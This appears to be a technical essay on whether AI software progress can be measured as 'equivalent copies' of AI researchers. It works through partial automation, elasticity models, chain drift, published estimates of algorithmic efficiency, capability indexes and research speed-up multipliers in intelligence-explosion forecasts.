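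If 1% more copies would speed up research by 0.3%, and a new fine-tuning method speeds it up by 3%, then the method is worth about 10% more copies. This calculation works as long as extra copies still help, even if the method improves the choice of experiments, because only the pace of research matters. A company might be able to make the necessary comparison between its present staff of AIs and a slightly larger one.

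Multiplying many of these small steps is less reliable. If the models at the company with 1,000 AIs and 10,000 open questions double in speed four times, we can compare each model with the one before it and multiply the results, or compare each model directly with the original.

| Doublings of speed | Equivalent copies, step by step | Equivalent copies, compared directly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
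| 2 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 14 |
| 4 | 20 | No number is enough |

The order of events also matters. If the company buys chips first and expands from 1,000 AIs to 5,000, the first doubling of speed is equivalent to 3.1 times as many copies instead of 2.1. So two companies could end up with the same chips and model but record different amounts of software progress. These calculations all agree only when quality acts purely as a multiplier.

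Economists call a similar problem chain drift. It occurs when an index built from many short comparisons moves away from a direct comparison of the first period with the last. According to *Estimating the Benefits and Costs of New and Disappearing Products*, it is a serious problem for price indexes calculated from a retail outlet's scanner data.

A forecaster who only wants to know whether the next doubling will come sooner than the last can accept some drift. The answer depends on how much extra copies help now and how hard the next discoveries are, but the forecaster has to estimate both again after each step. Davidson and Houlden's model instead keeps *p* constant over dozens of doublings and lowers *r* on a fixed schedule.

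Large totals also can't be taken literally. At a *k* of 2, a million-fold gain in training efficiency is worth a trillion times as many copies, or about 40 doublings. If each doubling uses a new reference model, the trillion is the product of 40 comparisons, each with a different model, and a trillion copies of the first model might never match one copy of the last.

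## Why is the unit murky while humans still do much of the research?

After full automation, all the researchers are AIs, so doubling the number of AIs doubles the research staff. While people still do part of the work, the effect of doubling the AIs depends on which part people do and how much AI labour the company already has. Eth and Davidson call the unit "murkier" in this period but don't say why.

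The main reason is probably that, while humans still do much of the research, AI can help in two ways. It can do more work on the tasks it already handles, or take over tasks that people used to do. *GATE* calls these the intensive and extensive margins of automation. Extra copies of a model add labour to tasks that AI already handles, but they don't automate new ones. A forecaster who measures a newly automated task in copies therefore has to express the second kind of progress in units of the first.

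Models of fully automated research avoid this problem by leaving out human researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that recent models set research labour equal to computing power multiplied by the AI's efficiency, which assumes that AI supplies all the labour. Davidson and Houlden's equation *L* = *dS* rests on the same assumption.

### From half the tasks to 60%

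A small model that includes human researchers shows the difficulty. It is not Eth and Davidson's, and its numbers are only illustrative. Suppose research consists of many equally important tasks, of which AIs do a share *f* and people do the rest. People supply one unit of labour in total and AIs supply *A* units, so *A* = 10 means that AIs do ten times as much work as people. Each group spreads its labour evenly across its tasks, so every AI task gets *A*/*f* units and every human task gets 1/(1−*f*). The model leaves out the parallel penalty and the need for experiments.

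If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, the pace of research is

pace = (*A*/*f*)^*f* × (1/(1−*f*))^(1−*f*)

The exponents are the shares of tasks done by AI and by humans. When AI does half the tasks, doubling AI labour raises the pace of research by 41% (a factor of 2^0.5), no matter how little labour goes into the human tasks.

If a company has *A* = 10 and its AI does half the tasks, each AI task gets 20 units of labour and each human task gets 2, so the pace is the square root of 40, or 6.3. Suppose a better model can do 60% of the tasks. The AI labour is then spread over more tasks and the human labour over fewer, so each AI task gets 16.7 units and each human task gets 2.5. The pace rises to 7.8, which is 23% faster. With the old model, the pace grows as the square root of the number of copies, so the same gain would take 1.23², or about 1.5, times as many copies.

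If *A* is 100 instead, the same new model raises the pace from 20 to 31, or 55%, which is worth as much as having about 2.4 times as many copies. The extra value comes from the tasks that move from humans to AI. Each of these tasks used to get 2 units of human labour, and now gets about 17 units of AI labour in the company with *A* = 10 and about 167 in the company with *A* = 100. The same improvement to the model is therefore worth a different multiple of copies in each company, so it fails the condition for counting better models as more models.

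Doubling the number of copies also speeds up research more as AI does more of the tasks: by 41% when it does half of them, 87% when it does nine tenths and 100% when it does them all. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes the same effect qualitatively, with each software advance speeding up a larger share of the work as AI takes over more tasks. An improvement that makes research 41% faster therefore counts as a whole doubling of software when AI does half the tasks, but as only half a doubling when it does them all.

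### When no number of copies is enough

With an elasticity of 1, enough labour on some tasks can always make up for too little on others. If the elasticity is 0.5, it can't, and the pace becomes

pace = 1/(*f*²/*A* + (1−*f*)²)

This would be the pace if the tasks had to be done one after another and the time each took was inversely proportional to the labour on it. AI tasks are a share *f* of the work, and each takes *f*/*A* times as long as it would with one unit of labour, so together they take *f*²/*A*. Human tasks are the remaining 1−*f*, and each takes 1−*f* times as long, so together they take (1−*f*)². The sum is the time needed for one unit of progress, and the pace is 1 divided by that time.

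With *A* = 10 and half the tasks automated, the AI tasks take 0.025 and the human tasks 0.25, so the pace is 3.6. The human tasks take 91% of the time although they are half of the total. When the new model raises the automated share to 60%, the time for AI tasks rises slightly to 0.036, but the time for human tasks falls to 0.16, because people have fewer tasks and can put more labour into each. The pace rises to 5.1.

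Now suppose the company keeps the old model and runs an unlimited number of copies. The AI part falls to zero, but the human part stays at 0.25, so the pace can't exceed 4 and no number of copies can match the new model.

| AI labour *A* | Copies worth as much as automating 60% instead of 50%, elasticity 1 | The same, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 times as many | 1.4 times as many |
| 3 | 1.2 times as many | 2.8 times as many |
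| 4 | 1.3 times as many | No number is enough |
| 10 | 1.5 times as many | No number is enough |
| 100 | 2.4 times as many | No number is enough |

Nobody knows which elasticity is closer to the truth for AI research. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure a different one, between labour and computation. A low value seems likely for at least some pairs of tasks, since a company that can't tell which experiments are worth running gains little from writing the code for them faster. Cunningham and colleagues mention a "lack of taste" in AI agents as one way human labour could become the bottleneck.

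People can partly relieve such a bottleneck by moving to the work that remains. In Eth and Davidson's example, AI does 95% of tasks, so researchers can put 20 times as much effort as today into the last 5%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling on the pace is then 400 instead of 4. If *A* is 100, that ceiling is high enough for copies to remain a usable unit, and automating the last 5% is worth only about as much as having 1.2 times as many copies. If *A* is 1,000, automating the last 5% is again worth more than any number of copies. The calculation also assumes that everyone can do the remaining tasks equally well, which is doubtful if the last 5% is choosing research directions and most of the staff are engineers.

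### Which copies?

Eth and Davidson's definition begins with a company that can run twice as many instances of *all* its AIs. It is natural to think of those instances as researchers after full automation, but before then most of them probably serve customers.

Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies, with 95,000 serving customers and 5,000 helping with research. Its engineers halve the computing power each copy needs, so the same chips can run 200,000. If the company keeps the old proportions, 10,000 copies help with research, twice as many as before. If customer demand is unchanged, it can keep 95,000 copies serving customers and assign the other 105,000 to research, 21 times as many as before. Under the definition, the efficiency gain is one doubling in either case. But a forecaster who wants to compare a capability gain with that doubling needs to know how much the doubling helped research,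 and this depends on a business decision that outsiders can't observe.

Even copies assigned to research may have nothing useful to do, because people have to give them work and check the results. If each of 1,000 researchers can supervise 20 copies, the company can use 20,000, and another 20,000 copies of the same model would add nothing. A model that makes fewer mistakes might let each researcher supervise 40, which would double the useful AI workforce.

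### Gains from before AI did any research

Forecasters estimate the returns to research from history, and for most of that history AI did almost none of the research. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's finding that between 2012 and 2017 the compute needed to run image classifiers of a given accuracy fell by a factor of 18. The same chips could therefore run 18 times as many copies, slightly more than four doublings. But the extra copies added nothing to research labour, because image classifiers don't do AI research.

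The two halves of the definition therefore give different results. Counting copies gives four doublings, but comparing effects on research gives no answer, because extra copies of a classifier don't change the pace of research and any multiple of zero is zero. More efficient classifiers did help researchers by making experiments cheaper, but no number of extra copies would have had that effect.

Early language models raise a milder form of the problem. If a model speeds up research by a fraction of a percent, a forecaster can in principle compare the effect of a better model with that of extra copies, but both effects are too small to measure and their ratio could be almost anything. So a historical gain measured in this unit is either close to meaningless or a hypothetical estimate of what the gain would have been worth if AI had been doing the research.

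### Full automation has no single starting date

The unit has no clear starting point because full automation is not a single event. Davidson and Houlden consider definitions ranging from a tenfold rise in research labour at the weakest to a 100,000-fold rise at the strongest. These are about 13 doublings apart, and they expect AI to pass through the whole range. Software improvement alone would take more than three years to do so at the three-month doubling time they assume for recent software, or five months at eight times that speed.

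People still matter at the lower end, because the first fully automated researchers will be barely adequate at some tasks. Eth and Davidson point out that people could concentrate on the tasks that AI does worst. In the model with an elasticity of 0.5 and ten units of AI labour, a company that hands every task to AI has a pace of 10, and one that leaves a tenth of the tasks to people has a pace of 11. Doubling the number of AI copies raises the first company's pace by 100% and the second's by only 80%. With 100,000 units of AI labour, people would make almost no difference.

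Cunningham and colleagues separate what AI could do from what companies let it do. They count research as automatable once AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost. Companies might still employ people because of regulation or because they are slow to change. Davidson and Houlden's forecast excludes this possibility by assuming that nobody pauses the work to understand it, make it safe or assess the legal risk. A company that did pause for these reasons would face the supervision limit again, even if its AI could do every research task.

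### Valuing today's gains by their later worth

One way to clarify the unit is to measure a present gain by what it will be worth once AI does all the research. Davidson and Houlden do this implicitly when they measure recent software progress in parallel labour, although people supplied nearly all the labour at the time. At their three-month doubling time, four years make 16 doublings, or a 65,000-fold rise. That figure makes sense only as a statement about a future AI research staff, because better software didn't increase actual research labour 65,000-fold.

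The repair works well for a gain that only reduces running costs. A method that halves the cost of running each copy today will probably halve it later too, if it still works on the larger models of that time.

Gains in capability are harder to carry forward, because automation may depend on them. For example, a new training method might be the first to let models work for days without losing track of their aim. To value it after full automation, a forecaster would compare the automated researchers with the same AIs without the method. Those AIs might be unable to do some research tasks at all, so no number of them would be enough. Several methods could be indispensable in this way, and each would have infinite value.

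Other gains may turn out to be worth nothing. Eth and Davidson mention that telling a language model to "think step by step" improves its reasoning. This was real progress when researchers found it, but the instruction probably adds little to a model trained to reason at length, so an automated workforce would lose little without it.

Davidson and Houlden apply a single factor, *k*, to the whole historical gain, so they never have to value methods one by one. This is acceptable for a forecast that starts after full automation, where past gains are used only to estimate how fast future ones will come. But a single factor can't describe how AI speeds up research before full automation.

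### Tracking the automated share separately

The alternative is to use more than one number. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His model requires a separate variable for the share of tasks that AI can automate.

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* uses three production functions (formulas that turn inputs into output), one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. The inputs to each are capital, human labour, effective compute, general productivity and the level of automation. The outputs determine how much capital, compute and automation there will be in the next period. Better software contributes to effective compute, which adds AI labour on tasks that are already automated.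 It also makes the largest training run more effective, which allows AI to automate more tasks. The forecaster does not have to convert this second effect into an equivalent number of AI copies.

This approach fits the period before full automation much better, and that period may last years. In Davidson's simulations, the median time to go from 20% to 100% automation of tasks across the whole economy was 3.6 years, given that full automation arrives before 2100.

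Using the share of tasks automated requires the forecaster to make more assumptions. They have to estimate how much more effective compute it takes to get from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them, and how easily tasks substitute for one another. The share also needs fixed weights. Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, but automation changes what a task is worth. In the model with an elasticity of 0.5, half the tasks accounted for only 9% of the time once ten units of AI labour were working on them. A company that says AI does half its research could mean half of the tasks it had before AI, or half of the work that remains. The old weights also leave out new tasks, such as supervising AI.

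The AI Futures Project's model instead splits the work by skill. It tracks how far AI has automated coding, which lets a company carry out experiments faster, and how good AI is at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results, which it calls research taste. In the model, a company first reaches an Automated Coder, then a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers obsolete. Coding matters less as the company runs short of computation for experiments, while better taste gets more out of each experiment. A single count of equivalent copies would not show this difference between coding and taste.

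How a forecaster models the transition can matter more than new data. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its median date for full automation of coding three to five years later. It said the change came mainly from better modelling of how AI automates research, which had affected its views more than new evidence had. It also described many of the model's parameters as intuitive guesses, so tracking skills separately has made the assumptions easier to see but not much better founded.

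Davidson and Houlden tried a simpler version in the variant of their forecast that starts before full automation. Ord cites their paper as an example of combining human and AI labour, but the variant doesn't model the share of tasks that AI does. Instead, it assumes that AI initially makes software progress 10% faster, and that this boost rises steadily over five years to a maximum of between 2 and 32 times. The variant also keeps the forecast's rule for successive doubling times, which they derived by assuming that AI supplies all the labour.

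The published equations therefore include a feedback loop in the early years that shouldn't exist yet. With the variant's median settings and the boost held at 10% throughout, the rule alone would still make software progress about three times faster within roughly three years. That figure comes from running the equations, not from the paper. Part of the variant's higher chance of ten years of progress in one year therefore seems to come from treating a mostly human staff as if it were made of AIs.

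### Does *r* carry over from human research?

Eth and Davidson consider it lucky that forecasters can estimate *r*, the returns to software research, before the work is fully automated. The estimate helps a forecast only if AIs' returns would be similar to people's.

In Davidson and Houlden's formula for *r*, λα/β, β measures how much harder improvements become to find. It should carry over reasonably well from human to AI researchers because it depends mostly on the problems, not on who works on them. The parallel penalty λ, however, depends on the workforce. Eth and Davidson expect AIs to lose less from working in parallel than people do, because a company can copy them and let them share memories. But copies of one model may also tend to produce the same ideas and mistakes, which would increase duplicated work. With Davidson and Houlden's median values for the other parameters, *r* would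 rise from 1.2 to 1.6 if λ were 0.8 for AIs instead of 0.6, and fall to 0.8 if it were 0.4.

The estimate of the exponent α, which measures how much labour matters compared with experiments, comes from a period when companies were adding both people and chips. It may not hold when labour rises 900-fold while the stock of chips stays fixed. Eth and Davidson allow for this by lowering their best guess for *r* from 1–4 to 0.5–2. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure how well labour can replace computation.

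Recent data also pose a problem because AI now does some of the work that forecasters attribute to people. If the number of researchers doubles while AI makes each of them 20% more productive, research input grows 2.4-fold, or 1.26 doublings. A forecaster who counts only people will record one doubling and overestimate *r* by 26%. The computer vision data largely avoid this error because they end in 2022, but newer data on language models would not.

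So human research can provide a starting value for *r*, with wide uncertainty about λ and α. But *r* doesn't determine whether progress is accelerating today, because it describes a closed loop only when AI supplies all the labour. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that two feedback effects sum to more than 1: the direct effect of existing software on how fast researchers find improvements, and the effect that works through more capable AI. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, the direct effect is 0.75 and the effect through AI is 0.3 after full automation, for a sum of 1.05. If AI does a fixed half of the tasks and the elasticity between tasks is 1, the effect through AI is 0.15 and the sum is 0.9. AI would need to do about 83% of the tasks for progress to accelerate.

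If the share of tasks that AI does rises, progress could accelerate sooner, but the result then depends on how the forecaster counts the improvement. In the earlier example, with half the tasks automated and *A* = 10, doubling the number of copies and changing nothing else raises research labour by 41%. This raises the growth rate of software by 11%, but the remaining discoveries are harder and lower it by 16%, so progress slows by about 7%. If the doubling comes with a better model that does 60% of the tasks, research labour rises by 87%, which alone would raise the growth rate by 21%. If the forecaster counts the whole improvement as one doubling of software, the harder discoveries again lower the growth rate by 16%, and progress speeds up by about 1.5%. But matching that improvement with copies of the old model would take 3.5 times as many. If the forecaster therefore counts it as a 3.5-fold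 rise in software and keeps the same β, the harder discoveries lower the growth rate by 27%, and progress slows by 12%.

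## Do today's measures of software efficiency stand in for the unit?

Nobody records AI software in equivalent copies, so forecasters start from measures that researchers already track: the compute it takes to train a model of a given quality, the training compute that post-training methods save, the price of a given capability, and composite benchmark scores. To convert any of these into equivalent copies, a forecaster has to make assumptions about research work, and little evidence supports them.

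### Fixing a target and counting the compute

Measures of training efficiency depend on the performance level researchers choose as the target. Hernandez and Brown got their 44-fold fall for image recognition by re-implementing 15 popular open-source models, and Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the figure would have been different with another target.

Better algorithms look unimportant when the target is easy, because early designs could reach it with somewhat more compute. If the target is hard, early designs might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, so algorithms seem to explain nearly all of the progress.

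Ho and colleagues avoided choosing a single target in their 2024 study of language models. They took the formula for prediction error behind the Chinchilla scaling law and assumed that each parameter and each token of training text becomes more useful every year:

*N*_eff = *N* × e^(*g*_N × *t*) and *D*_eff = *D* × e^(*g*_D × *t*)

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens and *t* the number of years since a base date. Training compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so the compute needed for a given error falls at the rate *g*_N + *g*_D. Fitting the equation to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 gave a halving time for this compute of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The study left out everything developers do after the main training run. Official summaries still rely on evidence of this age. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for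 example, cites a 2024 study for its estimate of a two- to sixfold improvement a year.

The equation also assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given date. The study's lead researcher has since said in Epoch AI's newsletter that this is clearly false, and he accepts that the true rate of growth could be as little as a ninth of his estimate. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared developers using data on 809 models. They estimated that Microsoft used training compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, while DeepSeek used it only 2.3 times as efficiently. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Progress shared by all developers raised efficiency 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about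 3.5-fold a year.

### From 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The paper places models on a single capability scale built from many benchmarks, then compares models that share a training recipe but differ in size to measure how much capability rises with compute alone. On average, it rose by 0.168 units for each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of training compute. Better recipes added another 0.297 units a year at the frontier, so the compute needed falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

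Only three model families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA. LLaMA 2 alone gives a fourfold saving a year, LLaMA 3.1 alone gives a 20-fold saving, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues don't know why LLaMA 3.1 differs so much.

MIRI's figures for 2023 to 2025 measure catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. For each of 12 capability levels, the method fits a line through the models that used the least compute. The median slope is 16-fold a year and a weighted mean is about 60-fold, but individual slopes range from twofold to 30,000-fold. One commenter took this spread as proof that the method is unreliable. The estimate's author replied that he had no confidence in the particular numbers either, and gave 20-fold as his overall expectation, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

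There are good reasons to expect catch-up to be faster than progress at the frontier. Followers already know that a capability is possible, and they can train on the output of the model that first reached it. Newer models may also be better prepared for the specific benchmarks, and many of them reason at length before answering, which reduces the training compute they need but increases the compute needed to run them.

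The newest estimate is the lowest. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models from scratch, pairing each of seven model recipes with each of seven public text collections, all from 2019 to 2025. With budgets of 10^19 operations, better data gave a 12-fold gain over the six years and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The product of these gains is 44-fold, but the measured gain from the oldest recipe and data to the newest was only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han think their runs were too small to show many of the gains, and they left out reinforcement learning, the source of much recent progress.

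| Estimate | What stays fixed | Period | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Accuracy in image recognition | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Prediction error on text | 2012–2023 | About 3-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning | 2023–2024 | About 3.5-fold |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | To 2025 | About 6-fold |
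| MIRI | Average score on 10 benchmarks | 2023–2025 | 16-fold or 60-fold |
| Patel and Han | Score on 10 fairly easy benchmarks | 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |

The Epoch AI newsletter reviewed most of this evidence, but before the newest experiment, and gave a guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It cautioned that the guess might change from one day to the next.

If the conversion factor *k* is 2, equivalent copies double about every nine months at the table's lowest rate for language models and about every month at its highest. But one value of *k* can't suit both, because the gains differ in kind. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capability with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. If we count only the small model's own training, efficiency rose about 33-fold. The same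 chips could run only about 1.7 times as many copies, but the square-root rule would predict almost six times as many, and a *k* of 2 would predict more than a thousand times as many. This method also couldn't have produced a model better than any before it, since the small model needs a capable one to learn from.

### When the gain depends on scale

A single efficiency figure is valid only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. In that case, the old and new methods form parallel lines on a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute, and the horizontal distance between them is the gain. If the new line is steeper, the gain grows with the size of the run, so there is no single number to convert into copies.

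The older data can't show whether the slopes change or stay the same. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of their equation, and some that let the slopes change predicted held-out results almost as well as the version they chose. Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed parallel lines because they had too little data to test the alternative.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used new training runs to test whether the gain from a new method depends on the amount of compute. It defines the gain as *f*(*C*), where the new method needs *C*/*f*(*C*) operations to match what the old one achieves with *C*. The experiments compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, the older networks they replaced. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an undemanding level of performance and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Undoing four later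 refinements to the transformer barely changed how quickly its performance improved with compute, so those refinements seem to help equally at every scale.

The switch from LSTMs to early transformers improves efficiency by a factor of 352 when extrapolated to the training runs of 2023. Dividing compute between model size and data according to the Chinchilla law contributes another factor of 3.7, and all other changes contribute 2.6. The total gain is about 3,400-fold. The gains from the first two changes depend on the amount of compute, and they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

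The study extrapolates far beyond its experiments, whose largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters. Epoch AI objected that an earlier version extrapolated its results across five orders of magnitude. A small error in the LSTM's slope would alter the 352 figure considerably, but the two changes still account for most of the gain when the difference in slopes is 25% larger or smaller.

Even if the exact factors are wrong, a steeper line means that the measured rate of progress depends on which architecture is used for comparison. Suppose developers train the same kind of modern transformer, a "mixture of experts" that uses only part of the network for each token, with more compute every year, and discover nothing new after the first year. Its efficiency would rise by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stay at twice that of ordinary transformers.

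This matters for a forecast on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the usual assumption, that capability equals algorithmic quality *A* times training compute *T*, with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

If algorithms (*A*) and compute (*T*) both rise from 1 to 10, capability rises from 1 to 100. A researcher who divides capability by *T* will credit algorithms with a tenfold gain. If automated researchers then raise *A* to 1,000 while *T* stays at 10, capability remains at 100, so the better algorithms are equivalent to no extra copies until the company has more chips.

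Real progress probably depends less on scale than that. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because compute was growing, in which case they might look for different methods if that growth stopped. Epoch AI notes that capabilities kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* also reports signs of more genuine algorithmic change since 2024, including new optimisers and architectural changes.

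The benefit of better data could depend on scale in the opposite direction. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because large models have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They think better model recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits. A company with fixed hardware would have less use for such recipes.

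Mertens and colleagues attribute most of the best models' performance to training compute: 77% in 2023 and 88% by early 2025. Over that time, the training compute of the best-performing models grew almost 5,000-fold. But their method assumes that the lines relating performance to compute are parallel, so it can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of algorithms that only work with a lot of it.

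Equivalent copies avoid this problem for new improvements, since the comparison is always with a company's present AIs and chips. The problem remains when converting past figures. In the relation *S* = *T*^*k*, where *T* now stands for training efficiency, the value of *T* depends on the scale and the baseline, and no choice of *k* can correct for that.

Epoch AI says that no existing forecast explicitly treats growing training compute as a source of software progress. That is slightly unfair to Davidson and Houlden, who lowered their estimate of the returns to research for this reason. But their adjustment is based on image classifiers, and nobody has tested whether it holds for language models. The newsletter's author now thinks self-sustaining acceleration is less likely than he did before, though he still gives perhaps a 15% chance of software progress as extreme as five orders of magnitude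 in a year.

### Pricing post-training methods in compute

Most of these studies capture little of what developers do after the main training run, because companies publish little about the compute they spend on it. The compute-equivalent gain fills part of this gap. It is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement that a method such as better prompting provides. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) estimated this gain for methods used after training. According to a survey by Epoch AI, these rough estimates were usually between 5 and 30 for a single method. Epoch AI found only one figure for the yearly rate, a threefold gain that Anthropic estimated informally and did not explain.

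To convert this measure into copies, a forecaster must assume that extra training compute would have helped research as much as it helped on the benchmark, and then apply *k*. The forecaster also needs to know how much compute the method takes to run, which the measure doesn't include. Early reasoning models performed on tests of science and mathematics as if they had ten times the training compute. At a *k* of 2, a tenfold gain is worth 100 times as many copies. If reasoning takes ten times as many operations per task, the company can do only a tenth as many tasks at once, so the gain falls to ten times as many copies, and if it takes 100 times as many operations, there is no gain.

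Gains from several methods may not multiply either. Nobody seems to have measured this for a full set of post-training methods, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured it for changes to the main training run. The separate gains multiplied to a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the changes together gave a 7.9-fold improvement. If post-training methods overlap as much, three methods that each give a tenfold gain will together give far less than a thousandfold gain.

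No one has tested the compute-equivalent gain on research itself. That would require giving one group of AI researchers a better scaffold and another a model with more training, and finding out how much extra training the second group's model needs for the two groups to make equal progress.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

Prices come closer to measuring the part of the definition that a company can count, which is the number of copies it can run. If a given capability needs half as much compute to run, the same amount of compute can run twice as many copies.

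But customers pay for more than compute. To limit the effect of falling profit margins, *The Price of Progress* (2025) looks only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and offer as a service, so competition leaves little margin to cut. After also adjusting for the fall in hardware prices, it finds that prices fell about threefold a year, which it attributes to algorithms. As support, it cites a 3.1-fold improvement in energy efficiency between 2023 and 2025 with hardware held constant. If that is the total for two years, however, it comes to only about 1.8-fold a year.

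*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the threefold figure with the 8-month halving time for language models and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of fourfold a year. All three imply halving times of six to eight months, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the threefold figure comes from prices, which reflect the cost of running a model, while the 8-month figure measures the compute needed to train one. Under the square-root rule, a threefold fall in running costs corresponds to a ninefold fall in training compute, which is much closer to the newsletter author's guess of tenfold.

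Tadepalli uses the price evidence to estimate how fast the supply of AI research labour grows on fixed hardware. The compute needed to run a model that reaches a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, falls 3.2-fold a year. Because this estimate comes from few models over a short time, he pools it with three estimates of training efficiency and arrives at 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. In his simulations, knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress becomes self-sustaining, more than any other single piece of information would. Progress becomes self-sustaining in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

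The step from science questions to research labour is an assumption. Tadepalli treats quality and cost as interchangeable within a task, so doing a task very well counts the same as doing it adequately at a lower price. He considers this easier to accept for single tasks than for research as a whole, but doesn't test it. Rates of progress also vary by type of task. Mertens and colleagues found that, over the same period, shared progress cut the training compute needed 7.5-fold on their general benchmark and 11-fold on hard mathematics problems. The rate for choosing and running experiments could be higher or lower than both.

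Prices also miss what a new capability is worth, since, as with training compute, there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

### One score for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index has the opposite gap. It tracks the quality of the best models over many years but doesn't measure the cost of running them. If a company halved the running cost of its AIs and changed nothing else, its software would have doubled in Eth and Davidson's unit, but its score on the index would stay the same.

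The index uses the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues, rescaled to give friendlier numbers. They wanted to compare models that never took the same tests, so they fitted one equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(*a* × (capability of the model − difficulty of the benchmark))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%, and *a* is how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On this capability scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

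The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does stretching the scale while reducing every *a* to match. Ho, Denain and colleagues fixed both by choosing one benchmark as a reference. A model that scores 3 is therefore not twice as capable as one that scores 1.5, and a forecaster who wants to measure progress in doublings needs a conversion rate from another source.

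Training compute can be used to convert a capability gain into equivalent copies. If capability rises by 0.168 units for each unit of the logarithm of compute, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 equals about nine doublings of effective compute. At a *k* of 2, each copy of GPT-5 would then do the work of about 270,000 copies of GPT-4. The estimate is 36,000 with the slope from LLaMA 2 and 40 million with the slope from LLaMA 3.1. These estimates combine the study's figures with Davidson and Houlden's *k*, and they vary so widely that the index can't give a precise number of equivalent copies even if *k* is exactly right.

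Another possible measure is the length of task that a model can complete. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared their index scores with measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of how long people need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, where it matched closely (an *R*² of 0.85). By their formula, GPT-5 can manage tasks 48 times as long as GPT-4 can. This is a real test of the index, but it doesn't yield a number of copies, because GPT-5 may do things that no number of copies of GPT-4 could.

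Forecasters would do better to ask how much each point on the index speeds up research, as Cunningham and colleagues do. Their rough estimate of 9% per point is the closest thing to a test so far, although it describes people working with AI.

A single score also leaves out differences that matter for research. Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, than their overall scores predict, and worse on a test of working out where a photograph was taken. Gemini models show the reverse. Two models with equal scores could therefore be worth different numbers of research copies, and a developer could raise its model's score by improving skills that its researchers never use.

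The index is better suited to detecting a change of pace. In simulated data with moderate noise, Ho, Denain and colleagues could detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months. In the real data, they found that progress became nearly twice as fast around April 2024, shortly before the first reasoning models. But when they simulated data with no acceleration, they still detected an acceleration 38% of the time.

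## Can the effect on research be measured directly before full automation?

AI systems already work inside the companies that build them, so a forecaster might hope to measure their effect on research directly instead of estimating it from benchmarks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues for this. In 2024, AI models could reproduce about 20% of the published results in one benchmark, and fifteen months later they could reproduce nearly all of them. But only evidence from inside the companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much faster AI development now goes.

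The quantity to measure is the research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. The *AI 2027* forecast and the AI Futures Project's later model both use a multiplier of this kind. If a company makes as much progress in one week as the same people with the same chips would make in two weeks without AI, its speed-up is 2. The comparison is with the same company at the same time, so a company that progresses twice as fast as last year because it hired people and bought chips may have no speed-up. According to Davidson and Houlden, *AI 2027* put the speed-up at 5 for AI that matches the best human programmers and at 417 for AI that matches the best researchers.

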